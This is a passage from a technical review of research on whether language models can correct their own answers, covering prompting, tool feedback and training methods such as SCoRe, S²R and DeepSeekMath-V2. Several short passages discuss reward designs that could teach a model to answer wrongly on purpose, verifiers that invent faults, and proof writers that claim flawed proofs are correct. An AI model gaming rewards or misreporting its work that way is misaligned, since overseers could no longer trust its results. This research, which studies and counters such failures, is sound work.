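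A model that has the knowledge to find its errors but doesn't use it may need only a new prompt or a little training, while one that lacks the knowledge needs better training or outside information. To tell which applies, an experimenter could take a mixture of right and wrong answers that a model wrote naturally, present each as the model's own and as someone else's, and ask for the same review both times. Counting the right answers the model rejects would show whether attributing answers to someone else improves its judgement or only makes it more critical.

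## How the task and outside information change the result

A model that checks an answer by solving the problem again may repeat its mistake. Some tasks allow a much simpler check, and for others, a search engine, a set of tests or a proof checker can do some of the checking.

### Answers that are easy to check

Boolean satisfiability is the clearest example of a task where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Stav and colleagues give a formula with 19 true-or-false variables and 40 clauses. Each clause lists a few conditions and holds if at least one of them is true. There are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, ways to set the variables, but a model can check any one of them by going through the 40 clauses.

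The check also helps locate the error. One clause in this formula requires *x*₈ to be false or *x*₁₉ to be true, and another requires *x*₈ to be false or *x*₁₉ to be false. If *x*₈ is true, one of these clauses fails whatever the value of *x*₁₉, so *x*₈ has to be false. But changing *x*₈ may break other clauses, so repairing an assignment is still harder than checking it.

Stav and colleagues tested five models on 234 formulas, all of which had a solution. In a second prompt, they showed the model the formula and its first assignment, and told it to check every clause and correct any errors. They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 kinds of difficult reasoning task, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic problems. On these two benchmarks, the model wrote a separate critique before revising its answer. The table gives accuracy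 in per cent before and after revision.

| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, short answers | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

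On satisfiability, at most 2.1% of any model's answers went from right to wrong. Mistral Large had the highest share, which corresponds to a harm rate of about 6%, compared with a recovery rate of about 50%.

The gains on Humanity's Last Exam were smaller, and only DeepSeek V3.1's and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones and still gained 2.5 points, because it had few right answers to begin with. If questions have five options, guessing scores 20% on average, so a model that starts at 11% can improve by changing its answers almost at random.

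Stav and colleagues did not include an equal-compute baseline, but we can roughly estimate one for satisfiability. Suppose a model makes two independent attempts at each formula, and a program picks out a valid assignment if either attempt produces one. Mistral Large, with a 34.6% chance of success on each attempt, would solve 1 − 0.654² = 57% of the formulas. The same calculation gives 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 95% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 85% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. These are upper limits, because a formula that a model fails to solve on the first attempt is probably harder than average.

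Mistral Large did better than this when it revised, and the other three did almost as well. A second attempt with no check would have left accuracy unchanged on average, so the results are good evidence that these models can check an assignment. They are weaker evidence that revising beats starting again. Part of the gain may also come from the prompts, since only the second one described the clause-by-clause procedure.

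Stav and colleagues tested whether checkability explains the gains more generally by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score each of the 23 BBEH tasks for how easy its answers are to verify. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with this score, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly, and 0.54 with how much reasoning the task required. Its correlation with initial accuracy was only 0.05, so the pattern does not simply reflect how much room the models had to improve.

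Individual tasks fit the pattern less well. Film recommendation, which scored 8 out of 100 for verifiability, does fit, losing 4.3 points. But bracket matching had the highest score, 83, and gained only 3.1 points, while logic puzzles scored 36 and gained the most, 16.2 points. Correlations for single models ranged from 0.13 to 0.68. The verifiability scores also came from language models, and may not match how well the tested models could check answers.

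Three word games gave more varied results. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to three target words and away from three decoys. There is no definite test of a good clue. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also replaced most of its clues (85%) but improved slightly.

### The same revision task for people and models

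People can improve their own work on a second reading, even without new information. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and five models the same three tasks and the same instructions:

- In MalAlgoQA, they read a maths question and a chosen answer, which might be wrong, and picked the one of four explanations that would lead to it.
- In TISER, they answered questions about the order of events in a text.
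- In the third task, they read a film review and estimated the rating from 1 to 10 that its writer had given.

In the second pass, the models received the task again with an earlier answer and decided whether to keep it. The first two columns below give accuracy in per cent. The third gives mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true rating, so lower is better.

| | MalAlgoQA | TISER | Film ratings (error) |
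|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 | 2.43 → 2.00 |
| Mistral Large | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 | 1.76 → 1.86 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 | 2.01 → 2.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 | 1.59 → 2.06 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 | 1.76 → 2.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 | 1.79 → 1.94 |

People improved on all three tasks. The models changed little on the first two and became worse at estimating ratings, although their first estimates had been better than the average person's.

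Tao and colleagues also tested whether revision is only resampling. Each model answered every question ten more times without seeing its first answer and ten more times with it. On MalAlgoQA, four of the five models did about equally well both ways, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did two points worse when it saw its first answer. On film ratings, all five did significantly worse when they saw theirs. Tao and colleagues report no significant gain from seeing the first answer, but their table includes one on TISER, where Claude scored 54.8% with its first answer in view and 53.0% without it.

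The models had some ability to detect their errors. On MalAlgoQA, they were 3 to 21 times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one. But right answers outnumbered wrong ones by at least three to one, so accuracy did not rise noticeably.

Part of the harm to film ratings came from the instructions, which presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When told to change a rating only if they could identify a specific error, the models revised much less often, and the losses shrank but did not disappear. The human second-pass results combine people revising their own answers with people revising someone else's, and another person's answer is new information. Majority-vote accuracy among people rose from 90.3% to 97.6% on MalAlgoQA, but the second pass had about nine answers per question, compared with four in the first.

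A later test included two newer models, and neither improved on MalAlgoQA. GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1% and GPT-5-mini from 96.8% to 96.4%.

### What the information argument proves

Tao and colleagues explain their results with information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. Let *X* be the question, *Y* the right answer and *A*₁ the model's first answer. The model produces *A*₁ from the question, its fixed weights and random sampling. For a given question and model, *A*₁ therefore carries no further information about *Y*:

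$$I(Y; A_1 \mid X) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad H(Y \mid X, A_1) = H(Y \mid X).$$

Here *I* is the information that one quantity provides about another, and *H* is the remaining uncertainty. According to the equation, reading the first answer cannot reduce uncertainty about the correct answer. Tao and colleagues conclude that revising without outside information amounts to generating a new answer conditioned on the old one.

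The equation is correct, but it describes an ideal reader with unlimited computing power. For a satisfiability formula, the clauses already determine which assignments work, so *H*(*Y* | *X*) is zero before the model writes anything. The model can still be wrong because it has not done enough computation to find a valid assignment. A first attempt can help by giving the model something to check. The same equation applies to people who reread their own answers and to a chain of thought, which can improve accuracy without adding outside information.

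The quantity that Tao and colleagues measured is also different from the one in the equation. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are a model's chances of giving the right answer in the first and second pass, they calculate

$$\Delta I_{\text{emp}} = \log_2 \frac{p_2}{p_1}.$$

A rise in accuracy from 50% to 80% gives a gain of 0.68 bits, and a fall gives a negative number, although information in the strict sense can never be negative. The researchers acknowledge that the measured value is a change in accuracy expressed on another scale. A model can also raise its accuracy by computing more, without learning anything from outside.

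The argument is stronger when the model lacks a fact. If neither the question nor the model's weights contain a person's birthplace, the model can't find it by rereading. Predicting a film rating from a review is similar, because the review does not fully determine the number its writer chose. Once a model has made its best estimate, more thought can do little to improve it, and a prompt that encourages disagreement may make it worse. On tasks like satisfiability, where the question contains all the information needed, researchers still have to test whether the extra computation helps.

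### Answers that keep changing

On yes-or-no factual questions, a model can do little to check its answer except answer again. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked models 3,270 BoolQ questions and followed each first answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 79.2%, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 83.6% to 78.7%. Llama-3.1-8B changed 58.8% of its correct answers and ended with 49.2% accuracy, about the same as random guessing.

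Over ten rounds of the same prompt, GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions. A model that kept the answer it rated as better supported would not switch back and forth like this. The prompt itself seems to cause much of the switching.

Zhang and colleagues chose "Are you sure?" as a fair prompt because it does not say that the answer is wrong. They estimated how strongly Llama-3-8B favoured the right answer at each layer, and the pattern was very similar to the one produced by "You are wrong." A prompt may therefore imply doubt even if it does not call the answer wrong, although the neutral prompt that Liu and colleagues used brought small gains.

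Repeating the original question after "Think and answer again" reduced the damage. GPT-4o's second answers were then right 83.6% of the time, almost as often as its first, but Llama-3.1-8B improved by only about three points. The researchers attribute the effect to models giving too much weight to the last part of the prompt.

Models had more ways to go wrong on longer tasks. In ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 35.1% to 14.2% after it reflected on its first attempt. Zhang and colleagues asked for reflection every time and did not tell the model whether it had succeeded, whereas Shinn and colleagues asked for it only after a failure. In one case, a model had succeeded by moving two pillows to a sofa one at a time. On its second attempt, it tried to save time by carrying both at once, which the game does not allow.

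### What tools add

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared eleven correction methods on seven benchmarks, using about 100 questions from each. They ran Reflexion with and without external tools such as web search. Without tools, Reflexion lowered average accuracy on five of six benchmarks, by 10 to 19 points. With tools, it raised accuracy on all six, by 2 to 8 points.

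Tools were not always necessary. Self-Refine, which uses none, raised the average from 75.1% to 81.8% on MATH and from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K. But a single answer with a chain of thought reached 92.0% on GSM8K, so revision had no advantage there. The largest gain was on GPQA, from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA's science questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a starting score below that suggests a problem with the first prompt or with extracting the answers. Tie and colleagues also compared the methods with single answers rather than a vote among several answers, so it is hard to attribute the gains to correction.

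On the three hardest benchmarks, Chain-of-Verification corrected 40.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right answers wrong. RARR, which searches for evidence and edits the answer to match it, corrected 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong. At these rates, Chain-of-Verification would raise accuracy only for a model that starts below about 84%, while RARR, with search, would still help up to about 91%. Most methods made little difference for DeepSeek-V3, which already had high initial scores.

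*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tests what a tool contributes more directly, because it compares the full procedure with a version that removes only the tool. In the full procedure, a model answers a question, writes search queries about its answer, reads short extracts from the web pages that Google returns, and then writes a critique and a revision. In the version without the tool, the model writes the evidence itself. The table shows the percentage of exactly right answers from ChatGPT on 500 questions from each of three sets.

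| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a chain of thought | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Vote among ten answers | 52.6 | 75.4 | 35.8 |
| Searching while answering | 52.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 |
| CRITIC without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| CRITIC with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |

Search accounts for most of CRITIC's gain on AmbigNQ and HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, a model that could search during its first attempt did almost as well as CRITIC, so the search results mattered more than the critique. On AmbigNQ, search helped only when the model used it to check a draft. On TriviaQA, a vote did just as well as CRITIC.

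Gou and colleagues also compared critiques with fresh attempts, using the answer key in one method to revise only the wrong answers and in the other to keep the best of several new samples. Revision scored 3.3 points higher on average for ChatGPT, which suggests that the retrieved evidence helped the model find better answers as well as showing it which ones to change.

A tool's value depends on how much its output reveals about the answer. In a second experiment, ChatGPT wrote short programs to solve GSM8K problems, and a Python interpreter ran them. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter's output and to 77.0% without it. An interpreter reports crashes and prints the result, but its output doesn't show whether the program solves the right problem. A program that leaves out one of the costs in a word problem will still run normally.

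CRITIC's third experiment overstates the benefit of feedback because the program that guided the model's revisions also measured the final result. The program scored the model's text for toxicity, and the model was given the score and rewrote the text until the score fell below 10%. The chance of toxic output fell from 19.2% to 4.0% with the program and rose slightly without it.

Tests for code give more information than an interpreter alone because they compare a program's output with the expected output. Once a program fails, the model can either repair it or write a new one. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared the two using the same total number of samples. Repair was not always better, especially with few samples, and it was hard to predict when it would help. Repair worked better when the first attempts were more varied. With ten samples, it may be better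 to write several different programs first than to repair the first failure nine times.

In mathematics, a model can get stronger feedback from a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. If a step fails, the checker reports where, and often what remains to be proved. An accepted proof establishes the formal statement for every case, whereas a set of tests can miss a bug. The loop can therefore keep accepted proofs and revise only rejected ones, as it could with oracle labels, but without needing an answer key. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, because the model could prove an easier or slightly different claim.

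Kamoi and colleagues conclude from their survey that correction works when reliable external feedback is available. With such feedback, the model does not need to find its own errors, but it still has to use the feedback to improve its answer.

### When correct feedback is not enough

The simplest feedback tells a model only whether its answer was right. Tao and colleagues gave their five models this feedback after each MalAlgoQA answer. The models kept at least 97% of their right answers but often failed to correct the wrong ones. With one of four options ruled out, random guessing among the rest would succeed 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its errors and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, while GPT-4o corrected 33.4%, about the same as chance. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected about 17%, well below chance, perhaps because they still favoured their original answers.

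More detailed feedback does not always lead a model to correct its answer. *Feedback Friction* (2025) tested critiques that targeted a model's mistake and came from a source with access to the correct answer. Models could still persist with their wrong answers, as Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*.

A written critique may be vague or misleading even if its writer knows the answer. Jiang and colleagues therefore used writing tasks for which a program could report every remaining fault exactly. In one set, a text had to have a certain number of words and keep certain phrases. After each draft, the program gave the current and required word counts, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. The other two sets had rules about which words must appear and where, and about the number and length of sentences. Each set had 480 cases, and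 each model could make up to eight revisions.

Success rates for the 19 models ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one draft, including the first, met all the requirements.

| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 |
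| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1 | 54.8 | 97.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had almost no difficulty with the tasks, so the failure to use exact feedback is not a general limit of language models. But the tasks were too easy to show how these two models would respond to correct feedback on a hard proof or a large program.

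Size did not explain the differences among the smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B did much better than Qwen3 32B on exact length, although it has a quarter as many parameters. When Llama revised drafts by Qwen3 14B, it met the requirements in 84.6% of cases, compared with 15.8% when Qwen3 14B revised them itself, so Llama's advantage did not come only from writing better first drafts.

The researchers then varied only the number of words that a model had to add or remove, and found that models responded in characteristic ways. Qwen3 32B could cut too much when shortening a text and add too little when lengthening one. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything from removing 10 words to adding 20.

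In 85% of the cases where a model failed to hit an exact length, it produced a draft identical to an earlier one, and in more than half it ended with the same draft three times in a row. Cases with more repetition by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, even after adjusting for how far the draft was from its target.

One possible cause of the repetition is that the model keeps copying from the earlier conversation. When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B began to repeat themselves, Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier drafts and feedback and kept only the current ones. The share of cases in which the model stopped repeating at the next step rose by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. But the final success rate rose by only 11 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and 5 points for GLM, to 8.3%. On other tasks and models, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more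 likely.

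## Training models to correct themselves

Besides using prompts and outside feedback, researchers can train a model to correct its answers. Since 2024, several groups have used such training to get models to improve their answers by revising them, where revision with prompting alone had made the answers worse. However, much of the gain usually comes from better first answers, which ordinary training on the same problems can also improve.

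### Why copying corrections fails

The obvious approach is supervised fine-tuning, which here means collecting successful corrections and training the model to reproduce them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH. They had the model answer each problem and then revise its answer. They built one training set from only the exchanges in which a wrong answer became right, and another by pairing a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem. The table gives the results in per cent, with the last two columns as shares of all problems.

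| Training examples | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong and right answers paired | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

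Every example in the first set ends with a changed answer, so the training didn't show the model when to leave an answer alone. The model then changed even more right answers to wrong ones than it had before training. Adding examples in which both answers were right reduced this problem, but the model also corrected fewer errors, and in the last row it corrected none. Kumar and colleagues use the term "behaviour collapse" for when a model gives its best answer first and then changes little or nothing.

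The other problem is distribution shift. A fixed set of examples contains the mistakes of whichever model wrote them, and the model in training soon makes different ones. For example, after training on paired answers, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, up from 47.3%. But when it revised its own programs, its success rate fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

### SCoRe: a bonus for improving

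Reinforcement learning reduces distribution shift because the model trains on answers it has just written, but it can still lead to collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them did not grow. This reward does not favour self-correction, because a model can earn it in full either by correcting a wrong first answer or by answering correctly at once and repeating itself.

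Their method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. The model attempts each problem twice, and the prompt between attempts says that there might be an error without revealing whether there is one. During training, each attempt scores 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.

1. The first stage rewards only the second attempt. It also penalises the model if its first attempts drift away from what the original model would write. The model then has little choice but to earn its reward by revising.
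2. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁) to the second, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two scores and α is a positive constant. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns α, the reverse costs α, and anything else leaves the bonus at zero.

Kumar and colleagues suggest an α above 1. If we simply add up the rewards for both attempts with α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one gets a total of 3, while two right answers get 2. Training could therefore, in principle, teach a model to get the first answer wrong. This does not seem to have happened, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

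In one example, the trained model had to find the remainder when a product is divided by 7. It correctly reduced the problem to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, its remainder after division by 7, and got 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

On MATH, SCoRe's first answers were right 60.0% of the time and its second answers 64.4%. The paper's main reported gain, 15.6 percentage points, compares the effect of revision before training (a loss of 11.2 points) with its effect afterward (a gain of 4.4). Of that gain, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The harm rate (the share of right first answers that revision made wrong) fell from 30% to about 2%, while the recovery rate (the share of wrong first answers that it corrected) rose from about 10% to 14.5%.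 SCoRe mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone, without the collapse that had resulted from imitation.

The programming result is better evidence of learning to repair. Before training, revision raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's score on HumanEval from 53.7% to 56.7%. After training, it raised the score from 52.4% to 64.6%. The model's first answers had not improved, so the whole gain came from the second attempt, and the recovery rate nearly doubled, from 17% to 32%. The model had trained on MBPP, so the skill carried over to new exercises of the same kind. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the 12.2-point gain from revision amounts to 20 of them.

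### What ordinary reinforcement learning achieves

Kumar and colleagues also trained a model on MATH in the ordinary way, to answer just once. Its first answers were right 61.8% of the time, more often than SCoRe's, but asking it to revise them lowered its accuracy to 59.4%. After a second attempt, SCoRe scored 2.6 points higher than this model did with a single answer, a difference of 13 of the 500 test problems.

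An equal-compute comparison was more favourable to self-correction. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, voting among 32 independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 attempts and revising each one raised it by 10.5 points.

The models trained with SCoRe are now old, and later researchers questioned whether its two stages were necessary. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reimplemented SCoRe, because Google had not released its code, and compared it with other methods using the same training problems and settings. In their own method, also called PAG, the model judges its answer and revises it only if it finds the answer wrong. Training rewards the verdicts as well as the answers. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems, before and after any revision.

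| Training | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 → 26.6 | 53.2 → 52.4 |
| One answer | 32.4 → 32.4 | 61.6 → 62.4 |
| Two answers, no special stages | 33.3 → 35.4 | 62.1 → 64.0 |
| SCoRe | 32.0 → 35.2 | 61.9 → 63.9 |
| PAG | 35.1 → 36.7 | 62.2 → 65.2 |

SCoRe did no better here than plain reinforcement learning on two answers, although Jiang and colleagues also saw the plain version change its answers less and less as training went on. PAG raised Qwen's accuracy by 12 points, but nine of those points were already there in the first answer, and ordinary training on one answer raised accuracy by more than eight.

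### Rewarding the check as well as the answer

PAG is one of several later designs that reward a model for judging its work correctly. An earlier one, *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has the model alternate between solving and checking within a single response until it accepts its answer.

S²R starts with supervised fine-tuning designed to avoid the failures described above. The examples contain up to three of the model's own wrong solutions, each followed by a check that rejects it, and end with a correct one. Training teaches only the checks and the final solution, so the model does not learn to make the mistakes. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward of +1 or −1 either for the last answer alone (the outcome version) or for every solution and every check (the process version).

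Ma and colleagues wanted models to check answers without simply solving the problem again. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave more accurate verdicts overall when it re-solved the problem than when it checked in some other way (77% compared with 62%), but it identified fewer of the wrong first answers (57% compared with 68%). GPT-4 supplied the example checks, and it re-solved the problem in 39 of 100 cases even when told not to.

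Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH rose from 51.0% to 81.6% after fine-tuning on 3,111 examples, and to 84.4% with outcome rewards. Little of this gain is specific to self-correction. Fine-tuning the same model on an equal number of long solutions from a reasoning model gave 80.2%, and a model that other researchers trained from the same base with reinforcement learning scored 82.4%. Llama-3.1-8B gained much less, from 48.0% to 55.0%. The main results give only final accuracy, so they do not separate better first attempts from better revisions, though Ma and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised the recovery rate and lowered the harm rate.

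The mathematics training also improved results in other subjects. Accuracy rose from 37.9% to 61.6% on a logic benchmark and from 40.8% to 50.9% on predicting the output of short programs. However, Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the model matched the logic score, so general training may explain that gain. In one of the paper's examples, the model checked its answer poorly. It was asked whether one can buy chlorine at a dollar store, given that such stores sell bleach made from it. It answered "False", wrote that this was "not necessarily incorrect", and then concluded that it was incorrect. It rejected "False" twice before switching to "True", which it accepted.

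Models trained only to check their solutions can also solve problems about as well as models trained to solve them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen2.5 models to judge their own solutions, without rewarding them for solving problems. Across six mathematics benchmarks, these models averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the same models trained to solve the problems. The largest model used about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart trained to solve problems.

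The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. After training to solve problems, the 7B model scored 70.9% on the 500 MATH problems, but Jiang and colleagues measured 76.0% for the same model with no extra training. Different prompts or scoring could explain the gap, but the training may also have gone badly. Training to solve problems had little effect on checking in the 1.5B model and worsened it in the 3B model. In the 7B model, it improved checking almost as much as training directly on checking did.

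### Learning from critiques with a known answer

Models often approve wrong solutions, so their unaided critiques make poor training examples. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCRIT, a method that gives the model a correct reference solution while it writes each critique. The model analyses the reference, then goes through another solution step by step, stops at the first error and writes a correction. It then checks the correction, and SCRIT discards the critique if the correction fails. Critiques of about half of the 665,000 solutions passed. The training examples leave out the reference, so the model has to learn to critique solutions without one.

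SCRIT has no separate reward. It fine-tunes the model to imitate the critiques that survive. For Qwen2.5-72B, the effect depended on whose solutions it reviewed:

- On deliberately incorrect solutions, the share of right final answers rose from 39.7% to 50.0%.
- On an equal mix of right and wrong solutions, it rose from 57.7% to 62.1%.
- On the model's own solutions, it rose from 61.7% to 62.9%.

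Even the last gain came almost entirely from one of the eight benchmarks, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Without that benchmark, the average gain on the model's own solutions would be about 0.2 points. The training solutions came from seven other models, so the model may again have learned to fix mistakes unlike its own. It also had less to fix in its own solutions, because many were already right.

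Tang and colleagues trained models of three sizes. The table gives their scores after training. The second column combines accuracy at finding the first wrong step with accuracy at recognising error-free solutions.

| Model | Right answer after critique (%) | Error identification (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.7 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.3 | 45.1 |

Larger models were much better at locating errors, but these scores do not measure how much each model gained from the training. Error identification rose by 5.7 points for a 32B model and by 7.3 for the 72B model, the two sizes compared before and after training.

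Training on mathematics also raised the 72B model's score on science solutions from 52.8% to 61.4%. Most of the gain again came from the multiple-choice science set, and the score on graduate-level questions fell slightly. Tang and colleagues did not compare SCRIT with ordinary reinforcement learning or report whether it improved the model's first answers.

Critique training can improve first answers. In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-70B on step-by-step critiques and corrections, first from GPT-4 Turbo and then largely from the model itself. They kept a critique of a wrong solution only if the correction that followed reached the right answer. On MATH, first-answer accuracy rose from 50.4% to 57.6%, and revision then added 0.2 points, or one problem in 500. On GSM8K, first-answer accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.7%, and revision raised it to 93.3%.

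Fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary solutions gave only 48.0% on MATH and 90.7% on GSM8K, so copying a stronger model's answers does not explain the gains. Zheng and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on the same problems. They found that a model needs to learn both to judge answers and to correct them. When they trained only on corrections, revision lowered accuracy on MATH from 55.4% to 49.8%, because the model still could not judge which answers needed changing.

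The critiques were more useful for choosing among samples. Removing solutions that the model judged wrong raised the accuracy of a vote over 512 answers on MATH from 65.4% to 68.4%. Training on MATH also helped with Python exercises, where first-attempt success rose from 76.2% to 84.1% and revision added 0.7 points.

### Correcting one step at a time

A model that waits until the end to check its solution may have built many steps on an early mistake. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes training that targets mistakes as soon as they appear. The first stage teaches the model to prefer a correct next step to an incorrect one. In the second stage, the solution already contains a wrong step, and the model learns to prefer continuations that flag the error and then correct it over those that ignore it. Both stages use preferences between pairs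 of texts instead of numerical rewards.

Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K. The first stage alone gave average gains of about 0.9 and 0.3 points, so most of the improvement on MATH came from writing better steps. The correction stage helped more on unfamiliar problems. On 272 university science and mathematics questions, the average gain was about 3.8 points with both stages and 1.3 with only the first. The paper does not include a baseline that rewards only correct final answers on the same problems.

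The method that flagged more wrong steps did not score higher. With Llama-3.1-8B, the new method flagged 33% of wrong steps and scored 51.0% on MATH, while a version of S²R flagged 55% and scored 48.7%. But that version seems to have had only supervised fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues reported 55.0% for the same model after reinforcement learning, though on a smaller set of MATH problems, so the comparison does not show that the new method is stronger than S²R.

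### A proof writer with a verifier that is itself checked

Answer keys are of little use for checking proofs, because a flawed argument can end in a true statement. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives the proof a score.

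A verifier rewarded only for its score can score a bad proof correctly while inventing the fault. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. When they added this judgement to the verifier's reward, the average quality of its analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

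The proof writer also had to assess its own work. Without special training, it tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. In the new training, it wrote a proof followed by a self-analysis, and if both had the right format, it received the reward

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,m.$$

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score the writer gives itself, and *m* is the quality of its self-analysis, from 0 to 1. Suppose that a proof has a fatal gap, so *s* = 0. If the writer calls it perfect, *s*′ = 1 and the reward is 0. If it gives itself 0 and describes the gap accurately, the reward is 0.24. If it repairs the gap before finishing, and then correctly judges the new proof complete, the reward is 0.76 + 0.24 = 1. Admitting a fault therefore pays better than hiding it, and fixing it pays best. (Training a model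 only to report its failures would stop at the admission.)

Using a large amount of computation, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked its proofs. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, and could refine the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The scores therefore reflect a combination of better proof writing, selection and revision.

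A smaller experiment isolates the effect of revision somewhat better. Shao and colleagues allowed a model up to eight successive attempts at 31 problems proposed for the 2024 Olympiad, and average proof scores improved substantially with more attempts. But the verifier that scored the proofs came from the same training process as the model that wrote them, so both could have missed the same errors. Shao and colleagues also did not compare the proof-writing model with one trained on the proof score alone, and they tested only mathematics.

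### What a trained skill shows

Training can reverse the losses that earlier experiments found when they prompted models to correct themselves. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 11 points on MATH when it revised its answers, and afterwards it gained 4. It had no outside feedback in either test, but the information it needed had come from an answer key during training. Other methods relied on reference solutions, expert marks or a stronger model, so they are harder to apply where nobody can tell which answers are right.

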